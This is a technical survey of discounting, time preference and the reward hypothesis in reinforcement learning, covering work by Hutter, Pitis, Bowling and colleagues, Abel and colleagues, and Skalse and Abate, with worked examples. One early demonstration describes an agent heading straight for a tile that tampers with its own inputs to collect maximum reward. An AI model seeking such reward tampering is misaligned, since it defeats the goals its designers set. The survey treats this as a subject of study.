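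Aslanides built small versions of these agents that run in a web browser, and some of the demonstrations show how the horizon affects behavior. In one maze, a Bayesian agent with a finite horizon explored most of the area near the entrance, then skipped the rest of that area and went deeper, where it expected more reward. In another, the agent could reach a tile that changed its own inputs so that every later observation carried the maximum reward. It searched for the intended source of reward until the tile came within its planning horizon of six steps, then headed straight there. With a longer horizon, it would have discovered the tile sooner.

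Random choice can supply the exploration that AIXI lacks. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that this agent's value converges to that of the optimal policy in any countable class of environments that includes the true one, but the guarantee covers only the long run. Aslanides ran Thompson sampling 50 times in a grid of 100 squares with one source of reward, and it never found the source in the first 50 steps. The AIXI-like agent began earning reward much sooner. Aslanides attributed the difference to Thompson sampling's tendency to commit to irrelevant plans.

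### Irreversible mistakes

The lever example assumes that the agent can always go back to A. Hutter describes a pair of worlds in which it can't. In both, the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where it gets a reward of 1 at every later step, or to "hell", where the reward is always 0. The two worlds differ only in which action leads to heaven. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by acting, and whatever rule it follows, it does badly in at least one of them.

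Raising γ towards 1 helps only when mistakes are reversible. A hundred steps of exploration without reward use up 63 per cent of the total discount weight at γ = 0.99, 9.5 per cent at 0.999 and 1 per cent at 0.9999. A sufficiently patient agent therefore loses little by testing almost anything it can recover from, but if it steps into hell, it loses all later reward at any γ.

Suppose lever B now gives 1 for ever with probability 0.1, is a trap that ends all reward for good with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives nothing and lets the agent return to A. If we multiply values by 1−γ, A is worth 0.6, and trying B is worth 0.1 + 0.48γ, which is always below 0.58. However patient the agent is, it never tries B, so it never learns whether its caution was justified. If the chance of the trap is 0.05, trying B is worth 0.1 + 0.51γ, and an agent with γ above about 0.98 tries it, despite estimating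 a 5% chance of losing all future reward.

Hutter suggested counting an agent's wrong decisions instead of its lost rewards. The step into hell then counts as one mistake, and he thought it unfair to blame an agent too much for a single decision it had too little information to get right. The usual definition of asymptotic optimality is similarly lenient. It compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position, and every policy earns 0 in hell. An agent that has just ruined itself therefore counts as optimal, which should not reassure a designer who cares about the reward itself.

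Regret, a stricter measure, compares the agent's total reward with that of a policy that was optimal from the start. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step goes to zero, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Many results in reinforcement learning, including Boone and Tuynman's, rest on a similar assumption, but Hutter points out that it can fail in everyday life, for example when someone loses an arm.

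### Leaving the discounting to the environment

Shane Legg and Hutter wanted to measure an agent's intelligence by how much reward it collects across all computable environments, with simple environments counting more. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they observed that geometric discounting would keep the total reward finite and determine how much early rewards count compared with late ones. To avoid choosing a γ, they dropped discounting and admitted only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. An agent's value is then its expected undiscounted total reward.

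This agent has no time preference of its own. If an environment gives a reward of 1 at step 1,000,000 and nothing before, the agent will wait for it. But an environment whose total reward is bounded by 1 can't keep giving rewards of the same size forever. For example, it can give at least 0.01 on no more than 100 steps. Steady is therefore not allowed until someone shrinks its rewards over time, and whoever does that chooses the discount function. If the environment multiplies the rewards of Steady and Invest by 0.9 per step, an undiscounted agent takes Steady, but at 0.95 it takes Invest. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) names geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to bound an environment's total reward.

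*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) follows Legg and Hutter and explicitly leaves any discounting to the environments. It requires only that each agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1. This excludes an environment whose rewards alternate between −1 and 1 forever, because their running total never converges. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) considers capping the size of the nth reward at 2^(−n), but instead requires only that the total reward converges for every agent.

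Weighting environments by simplicity also brings back some time preference. An environment that gives its whole reward at step k needs a program that specifies k, so its weight is roughly proportional to 2^(−K(k)). Hutter had preferred these weights for AIXI in 2003. Later rewards generally count for less, although a step with a short description, such as step 1,000,000, counts for more than its neighbours.

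Bounding the total reward doesn't stop the immortal agent from waiting, either. Its single reward grows the longer it waits but never exceeds 1, so Legg and Hutter's rule allows that environment even though it has no optimal policy. Their measure only needs to score a given agent, and it can still do that there.

Legg and Hutter also considered a philosophical objection to bounding the total reward. A game like chess can easily have a bounded total, but the whole universe, taken as an environment, has no notion of reward. They replied that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the state of the world and rewards the agent, and that the bound belongs to this goal system. That answers the objection, but it makes the timing of rewards part of the goal again, so someone still has to choose that timing.

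### A universal agent without a model of its world

AIXI and the other universal agents that theorists had shown to be optimal in some sense all model their environment. Kim and Lee describe AIQI, an agent that doesn't. It learns to predict the return that follows each possible action, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction but occasionally acts at random. They prove that, for a constant γ and any tolerance ε, AIQI's value eventually stays within ε of the optimum if its settings are fine enough. The proof also assumes that the true distribution of AIQI's returns is among the hypotheses it considers, which is a demanding condition because those returns depend on AIQI's own actions.

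The settings depend heavily on γ. AIQI has to wait H steps to see the return from an action, rounds that return to one of M levels, and includes it in its records only once every N steps. For ε = 0.1, the theorem requires the following:

| γ | Random actions, at most | Levels of return M, at least | Steps of return H | Recording interval N, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 66 | 104 |
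| 0.99 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 917 | 1,307 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 11,508 | 15,419 |

Kim and Lee extend the theorem to other discount weights, provided the ratio of each weight to the one before eventually stays below some fixed number less than 1. The effective horizon then has an upper limit, so a fixed H is long enough at every age. Quadratic weights fail this condition because their ratio, k/(k+2), rises towards 1. An agent with these weights would have to wait longer and longer to see the return from a single action. The proof therefore doesn't cover the growing horizons that Hutter recommended, though it doesn't rule out that a different agent of this kind could handle them.

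AIQI never stops taking some actions at random. In a world with traps, where a single wrong action can end all reward, AIQI will eventually take that action if it remains available. The theorem still holds, because it compares AIQI with the best policy from AIQI's current position.

Kim and Lee also tested a computable version of AIQI against an approximation of AIXI on biased rock-paper-scissors, a simplified poker game and a 4×4 grid. AIQI did better with the same limited computing time. They gave AIQI the horizons that the earlier AIXI program had used for each game, which were 4, 2 and 12 steps.

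## 2004 to 2026: which preferences can be written as rewards

Hutter's universal agents receive rewards from outside, and their designers assume that a stream of numbers can express whatever they want the agents to do. Richard Sutton stated this assumption explicitly in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling and colleagues explain the hypothesis's importance using a description of intelligence by John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If McCarthy was right and every goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards, anyone who fully solves reinforcement learning has also solved artificial intelligence.

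On some readings the hypothesis is trivially true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if a goal is only a rule that picks one action in each state, a reward of 1 for that action and −1 for any other expresses it. A reward that may depend on the whole history can also express any utility over finite histories. The hypothesis is no longer trivial when a goal is a ranking of all policies and the reward has to be Markov. Preferences must then satisfy more than the expected utility axioms for such a reward to exist.

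### A cliff walk that no single γ fits

Pitis showed with a small example that a discounted sum is a stronger assumption than it looks. An agent walks along a cliff for ever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Its designer gives walking on the low path for ever a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The designer also assigns utilities to some walks that change level:

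| Walk | Intended utility | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 | 100 |
| From the middle path, down at once | 80 | 80 |
| From the middle path, down after one extra step | 70 | 70 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 | −20 |
| From the high path, down as fast as possible | 70 | 70 |
| From the high path, the same after one extra step | 60 | 60 |
| High path for ever | 50 | −30 |

If the agent has three states, Markov rewards and γ = 0.9, only the values in the last column fit the other five walks. They give the middle path a higher value than the high path, although the designer wanted the high path to rank above the middle one.

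No other γ fixes this. On either path, postponing the descent by one step lowers the value by 10. Under a constant γ, postponing it by another step lowers the value by 10γ, then 10γ², and so on, so never descending lowers it by 10/(1−γ) in total on both paths. The middle path starts from 80 and the high path from 70, so staying on the middle path is always exactly 10 better, whereas the designer wanted it to be 50 worse.

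### Dynamic consistency gives a variable discount

The designer's numbers don't look irrational, so Pitis asked what a rational planner has to accept. He considered preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy for everything that follows. He avoided ranking single courses of events because they don't show how an agent would have behaved in situations it didn't reach, such as inside a dangerous region it passed close to but happened not to enter. He also assumed that the ranking of prospects doesn't depend on the date or on earlier events.

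An agent never has to choose between prospects that start in different states, since it is always in just one. Pitis argued that its designer does face such choices, and he applied the four expected utility axioms to them. He then added three axioms about planning:

- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: if two policies lead to the same behaviour from a given state, they are equally good there, even if they differ in situations that never arise.
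- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks two continuations the same way just before it takes an action and just after, while the next state is still uncertain.
- Horizon continuity: if the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

An agent that ranks policies by average reward violates the last axiom. Following Steady for n steps and then switching to Invest gives an average reward of 2 for every n, but following Steady forever gives an average of 1.

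The main result needs only a short proof. Fix a state s and an action a, and consider every policy Π that the agent might follow afterwards. Each Π has a utility before the action, U(s,aΠ), and an expected utility just after it, E[U(s′,Π)]. By dynamic consistency, both numbers rank the continuations in the same order, including random mixtures of them. The expected utility theorem fixes such numbers except for their zero and unit, so one must be a constant plus a positive multiple of the other:

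U(s,aΠ) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) E[U(s′,Π)].

The constant R and the multiplier Γ are the same for every Π, so R is a Markov reward and Γ acts as the discount factor. The proof does not show that Γ is the same in every state or for every action.

In the cliff walk, one more step on the high path turns a continuation worth 70 into one worth 60 and leaves a continuation worth 50 unchanged. The only straight line through these two points has slope 1/2 and intercept 25, so staying high has a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 0.5. Staying on the middle path turns 80 into 70 and leaves 0 unchanged, which gives a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.875. With these numbers, the agent has exactly the preferences the designer wanted.

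The same preferences could belong to an agent that doesn't discount but may fall off the cliff. Suppose each step ends in a fatal fall with a probability of 50 per cent on the high path and 12.5 per cent on the middle path. A modeller could then include the falls in the transitions, as with the machine that breaks, and use an undiscounted sum. But if the designer's preferences have nothing to do with falling, this model gives the agent false beliefs about the cliff. A multiplier above 1 can't be read as a survival probability, because no probability exceeds 1.

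The proof also assumes that drawing a plan at random before the action is equivalent to drawing it afterwards. An agent that follows Porteus's recursion cares when uncertainty resolves, so it doesn't treat the two as equivalent, and its values need not lie on a straight line.

Pitis's axioms imply, without any mention of rewards, that if some policy is optimal from every state, then some stationary policy is too. Let f be the rule the optimal policy uses at its first step. If the agent uses f and then restarts the policy from the next state, it does at least as well as if it had carried on, because the policy is optimal from there too. The agent can repeat this any number of times, and horizon continuity extends the conclusion to the stationary policy that uses f forever.

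### Whether the multiplier may exceed 1

Richard Meyer (1976) and Larry Epstein (1983) had derived similar recursions but concluded that the multiplier can't be above 1. They ranked single courses of events, allowed any sequence of steps, and assumed that utility is bounded. Pitis restates their argument. Suppose some step has a multiplier of 2. Its reward must be 0, or repeating the step forever would make the total infinite. But repeating it n times before a course of events worth 1 gives a utility of 2ⁿ, which has no bound.

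Pitis rejected the assumption that every sequence deserves a utility. A chess player needn't have a preference about a game in which the same pawn makes the same opening move for ever, because no such game is possible. To show how a multiplier above 1 can be harmless, he raised the multiplier for staying on the high path to 1.2 and made the path slippery, so that each attempt to stay fails half the time and drops the agent to the middle path. If the agent then goes straight down, the utility U of always trying to stay high satisfies

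U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5.

An agent that stayed up forever would collect an infinite total, but the probability of that is zero. Each further step multiplies the weight by 1.2 and the probability of still being up by 0.5. Their product is multiplied by 0.6 at each step, so the expected total is finite.

Whether such preferences count as rational then depends on the path. If the agent kept its footing nine times out of ten, the product would grow by 8 per cent per step, the distant future would never stop mattering, and horizon continuity would fail. This is odd if the axioms are meant to describe what an agent wants, since the same rewards and multipliers could become irrational just because the agent slipped less often. Meyer and Epstein's stricter rule avoids this dependence, but it requires the agent to have preferences over events that can't happen.

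Economists who let the discount factor vary have adopted a similar long-run condition. Benthall and Lujan report that John Stachurski and Junnan Zhang require the factor to be below 1 only on average in the long run, and that Bellman's method still finds the best policy. In other economic models, discount factors differ between people, and more patient people accumulate more wealth. A model by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith used such differences to reproduce the extreme concentration of wealth in real data.

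In 2017, Martha White proposed that the discount factor in reinforcement learning should depend on the transition, with values between 0 and 1. Her reasons were practical, such as letting one formula cover both endless tasks and tasks that come in separate episodes. For example, suppose someone carries a robot back to the entrance each time it leaves a maze. The factor can be 0.99 inside the maze and 0 on the way out, so that later runs don't affect how the robot values the current one. Pitis's theorem justifies this practice in terms of preferences and extends it to factors above 1.

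### Rewards that are right only about the best policy

A designer who insists on a constant γ can still make the agent behave perfectly. Let U*(s,a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and U*(s′) the best achievable utility from the next state. Pitis sets the reward to

R(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γE[U*(s′)].

With this reward, the right side of the Bellman equation, R(s,a) + γE[U*(s′)], equals U*(s,a). The best achievable value in every state therefore equals the best achievable utility, and the same actions are optimal. For each γ, only one reward function gives the correct value to every first action followed by optimal behaviour. Pitis calls the MDP with this reward function the optimizing MDP.

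The last column of the cliff table comes from the optimizing MDP for γ = 0.9, which gives a reward of −2 for staying on the middle path and −3 for staying on the high path. The construction works for any γ below 1, even 0. At γ = 0, the reward for each action already includes the utility of everything that follows, so an agent that ignores the future makes the right choice. Optimal behaviour in a single environment is therefore compatible with every γ below 1 if we can choose the rewards to match.

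The optimizing MDP can mislead an agent that doesn't find the best policy. Suppose an agent on the high path learns to make the first jump but never the second. In the optimizing MDP, jumping and staying on the middle path is worth −20 and staying high is worth −30, so the agent should jump. With the multipliers Pitis uses, the true utilities are −2 for jumping and 50 for staying high.

Pitis proved that in a finite MDP the gap between a policy's true utility and its value is a linear function of the policy's shortfall from the best value. So a policy whose value is very close to the best in every state also has almost the best utility. But a larger shortfall in value doesn't always mean a larger loss of utility. In the optimizing MDP, staying on the high path and staying on the middle path both fall 100 short of the best value, but the first loses 20 in true utility and the second loses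 80. Pitis thought this could be serious because human preferences may be so complex that no agent will ever find the best policy for them.

He suggested giving the agent Γ as well as R, or letting it first choose a broad goal and then solve a separate MDP for that goal. The first option requires a designer to set many numbers, and small changes in them can have large effects. For example, raising a constant discount factor from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a steady reward by 11 per cent.

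### Memoryless preferences and additive ones

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached almost the same formula with a single addition to the expected utility axioms. They rank lotteries over finite trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions that end after some number of steps. Their memorylessness axiom requires that if two futures start from the agent's current state, the agent ranks them in the same way whatever path brought it there. By the argument that Pitis used, the utility of a transition t followed by a trajectory τ is then

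u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

where r(t) is a reward and m(t) a positive multiplier. Two numbers per transition replace one number per trajectory. The rewards are fixed except for their unit, and the multipliers are fixed wherever something of value can follow. The approach is simpler than Pitis's, but the agent can no longer care about a risk that it ran and escaped, unless the trajectory records it.

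Under memorylessness, the past can change how strongly an agent cares about the future, but not the order of its preferences. Suppose a traveller chooses between a hike (reward 3) and a bus tour (reward 2) today, and between a concert (reward 10) and a museum (reward 8) tomorrow. The hike is so tiring that everything the next day counts for only a fifth as much. The traveller prefers the hike if the trip ends today, and prefers the concert after either activity. But the traveller prefers the bus tour and museum together, worth 2 + 8 = 10, to the hike and concert, worth 3 + 2 = 5.

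A plain sum of rewards can't represent such travellers. It requires a stronger axiom, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. If two lotteries each have a branch with the same probability and the same past, replacing that past with another in both must not change how the agent ranks them. The traveller violates this axiom. Suppose one coin toss leads to the concert on heads and nothing on tails, and another leads to the museum on heads and a small prize worth 1 on tails. If a bus tour precedes the heads outcome in both, the traveller prefers the first toss by 10 to 9. If the hike precedes it instead, the traveller prefers the second by 2.6 to 2.

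To see why additivity forces every multiplier to be 1, take a trajectory τ with a utility other than 0. An even chance of τ or nothing is as good as an even chance of nothing or τ. Additivity lets us put the transition t in front of the first outcome on each side, so an even chance of t·τ or nothing is as good as an even chance of t alone or τ. In utilities,

r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ), so m(t) = 1.

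Memorylessness doesn't guarantee a constant γ below 1, because it lets the multiplier vary, and additivity excludes one, because it rules out time preference altogether. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh instead build γ into the probability that the process ends. If each step already ends the process with probability T, they raise that probability to 1 − γ(1 − T), so T = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 give 0.19. This is Shapley's stopping probability again, and it doesn't account for an agent that is sure to survive and still wants its rewards early. That agent's preferences must include the multiplier and apply the same one to every transition.

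Some goals satisfy an even stronger condition, under which only the starting and final states matter. The utility of a trajectory is then φ(end) − φ(start) for some function φ of the state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and tennis as examples and contrast them with gymnastics and diving, where judges score the whole performance.

### Measuring a multiplier by comparing differences

Bowling and colleagues found a way to state the condition on multipliers as a preference between lotteries. Preferences only say which of two things is better, but lotteries can also show by how much. If A is better than B by as much as C is better than D, then u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). Moving the negative terms across and halving gives

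½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C),

so the agent is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. If the first difference is α times the second, the probabilities become 1/(1+α) and α/(1+α) instead.

Now let A and B be two histories, and suppose that putting a transition t in front of both multiplies the difference between them by γ(t). The agent must then be indifferent between these lotteries:

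- t·A with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and otherwise A

Bowling and colleagues call this condition temporal γ-indifference and require γ(t) to be between 0 and 1. For γ = 0.9, the probabilities are 10/19 and 9/19. If A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and t is a day with no reward, then t·A is worth 9 and t·B is worth 3.6. Both lotteries are therefore worth 126/19, or about 6.6.

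Their theorem states that preferences over lotteries of finite histories satisfy this condition and the four expected utility axioms exactly when

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for some Markov reward r. To derive the formula, let A be the history h and B the empty history, which has utility 0, and define r(t) as the utility of t alone. The two lotteries are then worth u(t·h)/(1+γ(t)) and (r(t) + γ(t)u(h))/(1+γ(t)). They are equally good, so the numerators are equal.

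An agent with γ(t) = 1 has no time preference. Say it has an even chance of a holiday worth 10 or a working week worth 4, and must choose in advance which of them will be preceded by a day of waiting, worth −1. The lottery is worth ½ × 9 + ½ × 4 = 6.5 if the holiday is delayed and ½ × 10 + ½ × 3 = 6.5 if the working week is, so the agent doesn't mind which it is. An agent with γ = 0.9 would rather delay the working week, because that lottery is worth 6.3 and the other only 6. Bowling and colleagues prove that the condition with γ = 1 throughout is equivalent to additivity.

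They also state that the condition is equivalent to memorylessness if the multiplier can be 0 or any positive number. Their proof covers only positive multipliers, and the claim fails at 0. A multiplier of 0 makes the agent indifferent between all continuations after t, even if it prefers some to others when t doesn't come first. This matters because a multiplier of 0 separates the episodes of a task.

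In principle, the construction lets a designer measure rewards and multipliers by asking about preferences. The continuity axiom gives a utility for each single transition t and for the same transition twice in a row. Since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), the multiplier is u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. If one day at the beach is worth 10 and two are worth 19, γ is 0.9 for that transition. The formula fails when the reward is 0, so t must then be followed by something other than itself. The questions may also require comparing impossible histories, because Bowling and colleagues define preferences without reference to any environment. Pitis had refused to require comparisons of that kind.

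### What makes an endless policy better

The theorem concerns finite histories, but a policy may run forever, so Bowling and colleagues define how preferences over histories determine preferences over policies. One policy is at least as good as another if, after some number of steps, the agent always considers the first policy's history so far at least as good as the second's. They use the same rule to compare policies by accumulated reward, so the two orderings of policies agree whenever the two orderings of finite histories do.

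Without discounting, this definition works much like overtaking, so Invest is better than Steady. A policy with a higher average reward also eventually has a higher total reward, so this version of the reward hypothesis covers average reward as well as discounted sums. Pitis's horizon continuity, by contrast, excludes average reward.

But the definition produces some results that the discounted sum does not. At γ = (1/2)^(1/10), the factor at which Steady and Invest have equal returns, Steady's total after n steps is ahead by γⁿ/(1−γ) for every n from ten onwards. The lead shrinks towards zero but never disappears, so the agent strictly prefers Steady. Without discounting, the agent still can't rank Direct and Detour when c is between 0 and 2, so completeness over finite histories doesn't guarantee a complete ranking of policies.

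Some goals, such as visiting Rome infinitely often, don't fit the definition. Every finite history leaves open whether this will happen, so an agent that cares only about this goal has no reason to prefer one finite history to another. An undiscounted average over visits isn't a substitute, because it also depends on how frequent the visits are.

The preferences can be over the agent's own histories or over a designer's. In the first case, the agent can compute its reward from its latest experience. In the second case, the reward may depend on things that only the designer sees, and Bowling and colleagues let the designer multiply each reward by all the earlier discount factors before passing it to the agent. The agent then just adds up the rewards it receives, but the designer has to keep track of the product. The same method would make the cliff walk compatible with a constant γ, but the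 state would have to record the accumulated discount.

Psychologists have shown that people often violate the expected utility axioms, which might seem to refute the reward hypothesis for humans. Bowling and colleagues reply that behaviour in pursuit of a goal is different from the goal itself. This defends the theorem, but it limits the hypothesis to goals that someone can state as rational preferences. Sutton's claim also assumes that people's goals can be stated this way, which no theorem can settle.

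### Agents that choose at random

All these axioms treat a random choice by the agent like a coin toss by the world. Many learning programs instead add a bonus for the randomness of their own choices. They choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β is a positive number that controls how strongly they favour better actions. The independence axiom rules out the bonus because it requires a lottery's value to equal the average value of its outcomes.

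Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolved the conflict by applying the expected utility axioms only to plans without random choices, so that all the uncertainty comes from the world. For the agent's own choices, he used different axioms:

- The ratio of the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values, so other available actions don't affect it.
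- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.
- Better actions are more likely, and improving an action never lowers the value of having the choice.

If there are at least three actions, these conditions force the exponential rule. Let ψ(d) be the ratio of probabilities for two actions whose values differ by d. The ratio between the first and third actions is the product of the two ratios in between, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂). An increasing function with this property must be e^(βd). The second axiom then fixes the value of a state as

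V = (1/β) ln Σ e^(βQ), where the sum runs over the available actions.

This formula makes the agent value having more options. With β = 1, a choice between two actions worth 10 each is worth 10 + ln 2, or about 10.69, whereas a coin toss between them is worth 10. Over many steps, this added value can outweigh a difference in rewards. At γ = 0.9, a room with one action and a reward of 1 per step is worth 10, while a room with two identical actions and a reward of 0.5 per step is worth (0.5 + ln 2)/0.1, or about 11.9. An observer who saw the agent favour the second room might wrongly conclude that it gave higher rewards.

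Pitis doesn't recommend the rule when actions resemble one another. If a language model uses it to choose among eleven equally good replies, ten of which paraphrase the same answer, it will give that answer about 91 per cent of the time. The axioms also leave β undetermined, because doubling all rewards and halving β produces the same behaviour.

Random choice causes a further problem if multipliers can exceed 1. Pitis considers a single state with a safe action (reward 10, multiplier 0.5) and a risky one (reward −25, multiplier 2). The best deterministic policy always takes the safe action and has value 20. But the exponential rule gives every action some probability, and when β is below about 0.38, the equation for V has no finite solution. Horizon continuity excludes this case, because always taking the risky action would double the weight on the future at every step.

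### Rewards as a notation

David Abel and Mark Ho argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that rewards are like the words of a language and a rule such as the discounted sum is like its grammar. Together they define a preference between policies, which a reward of 7 can't do by itself. For example, the reward streams of Steady and Invest give a preference for Steady at γ = 0.9 and for Invest at γ = 0.95, so a designer who specifies only the rewards hasn't yet specified a goal.

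Abel and Ho call Bowling and colleagues' definition of a better policy a natural choice, but only one of several. In their list of goal languages, they rank average reward and Blackwell optimality as more expressive than Markov reward. This seems to contradict Bowling and colleagues, whose Markov rewards can already express average reward. Abel and Ho are probably assuming that Markov rewards are added up with standard discounting, while Bowling and colleagues allow γ = 1 and compare running totals.

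As in a language, different expressions can have the same meaning. A well-known example is reward shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. A designer who wants to encourage progress can choose a function φ of the state, with bounded values, and add γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for each transition. Over an endless run, the added rewards sum to

γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀) + γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁) + … = −φ(s₀),

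because all the other terms cancel. Every policy's value from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Abel and Ho use the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. Unless she also penalises slower days, she can collect rewards for ever by slowing down and speeding up again.

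Shaping preserves the ranking of all policies from each starting state, whereas Pitis's optimizing MDP preserves only which policies are best and can reverse the ranking of the rest. Two reward functions can therefore lead to the same behavior in an agent that always finds the best policy but not in one that doesn't. Shaping works only if the designer uses the agent's own γ. Suppose the designer leaves out γ and adds φ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward, where φ is 1 in one room and 0 in another. An agent with γ = 0.9 that starts in the room where φ is 0 and walks back and forth gains 1, loses 0.9, gains 0.81 and so on, for a total of about 0.53, although each round trip adds nothing to the undiscounted sum.

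## 2021 to 2026: preferences that no discounted Markov reward expresses

The axioms in the previous section determine which preferences have a Markov reward, but they don't make it easy to recognise a goal that lacks one. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, looked for such goals directly. They imagined a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants a learning agent to do but can direct it only through rewards. Alice can state her task in three ways:

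- A set of acceptable policies: each must have a higher value than every policy outside the set. In the strict version, the acceptable policies must also have equal values.
- An ordering of policies: some are better than others, and Alice may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length: for example, reaching the goal safely within thirty steps is best, and reaching a halfway point within twenty is second best.

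Alice can't change the states, actions, transitions or γ, and she considers only deterministic policies. A Markov reward expresses her task if the values it gives from the starting state match the task. For a task about trajectories, the returns must match instead.

### The same button in both rooms

Suppose an agent starts in a left room and moves back and forth between it and a right room, whatever it does. In each room it presses a red or a blue button. Alice accepts "always red" and "always blue", but not a policy that presses red in one room and blue in the other. A policy that presses x on the left and y on the right has the value

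V(x,y) = [ r(left,x) + γ r(right,y) ] / (1−γ²).

It follows that

V(red,red) + V(blue,blue) = V(red,blue) + V(blue,red),

because the same four rewards appear on both sides. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both be worth more than the two mixed ones, whatever the rewards and whatever γ is. Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this task, in which the agent must press a different button in each room. They also mention a larger version, "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

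Alice's preferences here violate memorylessness. After red on the left she wants red on the right, and after blue she wants blue.

Abel and colleagues proved that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward expresses. Some counterexamples are less troubling than this one. For instance, Alice might insist on a particular action in a room that the agent never enters. Bowling and colleagues exclude such demands by basing preferences between policies on the histories those policies produce.

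Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show when a Markov reward can make all the policies Alice accepts, and no others, optimal. It can do so exactly when she can list the allowed actions for each state separately and accepts every policy that keeps to the lists. So no Markov reward can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be optimal too.

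A reward can express more sets of acceptable policies if those policies may differ in value. Suppose Alice accepts every policy except "always blue". If red earns a reward of 1, blue earns 0 and γ is 0.9, "always red" has a value of 10, the mixed policies have values of 5.3 and 4.7, and "always blue" has a value of 0. But no reward gives the three acceptable policies equal values and "always blue" a lower one, because by the equation above, if three of the values are equal, the fourth must equal them too.

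### Finding a reward when there is one

Abel and colleagues also gave an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For each policy, it adds up how often the agent takes each action in each state, weighting a visit t steps ahead by γᵗ. The policy's value is the sum of each count times the reward for that state and action, so Alice's demands become linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards.

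In the strict version, the program requires all acceptable policies to tie and to beat every neighbouring policy by a margin ε, which it maximises. A neighbour is an unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. Checking neighbours is enough because an agent can improve any policy one state at a time, without the values ever falling, until it is optimal. Any such path from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one must pass through a neighbour. If the largest ε is positive, the program has found a reward, and otherwise none exists. For the two rooms, both mixed policies are neighbours, and the equation rules out a positive ε.

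The running time grows polynomially with the size of the environment and of Alice's list, but the list can be enormous. With 20 states and 3 actions, a complete ordering covers about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. If rewards must be 0 or 1, the problem becomes NP-hard for orderings of policies, so probably no fast method solves every case of it.

To see how often a reward exists, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. Most of the environments had four states, three actions and γ = 0.95, and most sets contained two policies. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies. If the agent visits every state, exactly two policies can be optimal only if they differ in a single state. One pair in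 ten meets this condition, which helps explain the results.

In another experiment, a program learned to cross a 4×3 grid with a goal and a fire, where 35 per cent of moves slipped sideways. Alice's two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, the program quickly learned to match one of them with the algorithm's reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The comparison is weak evidence about which reward is better, because the algorithm built its reward from the policies that counted as correct.

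### Several objectives

Skalse and Abate set a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all stationary policies, including randomized ones, in the same order as the goal does. They argue that the whole ranking matters because programs seldom find the best policy in a complex environment.

Suppose a designer has several Markov rewards with the same γ, and ranks policies using only their expected returns under those rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does. They compare this to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that the utility of a group must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

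For example, a carer can feed one of two dogs at each step, which gives that dog a reward of 1. If the carer feeds the first dog with probability p and γ is 0.9, the dogs' expected returns are 10p and 10(1−p). A carer who wants the worse-off dog to do as well as possible chooses p = 1/2, so that each gets 5. If a single reward function instead gives a for feeding the first dog and b for feeding the second, the expected return is 10[ap + b(1−p)]. This is linear in p, so p = 1/2 can't be its only maximum.

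The exception for this rule is an environment where the same objective is the lowest under every policy, so that the others never matter. Skalse and Abate find similarly narrow exceptions for three other rules:

- Reach as many targets as possible. This fails if any policy reaches some target that another policy misses.
- Maximise one objective while keeping another above a floor. This fails unless the two objectives rank policies alike, or the floor makes no difference because every policy meets it or none exceeds it.
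- Put safety first and use profit only to break ties. This fails unless one objective never varies, or the two rank policies in the same or exactly opposite order.

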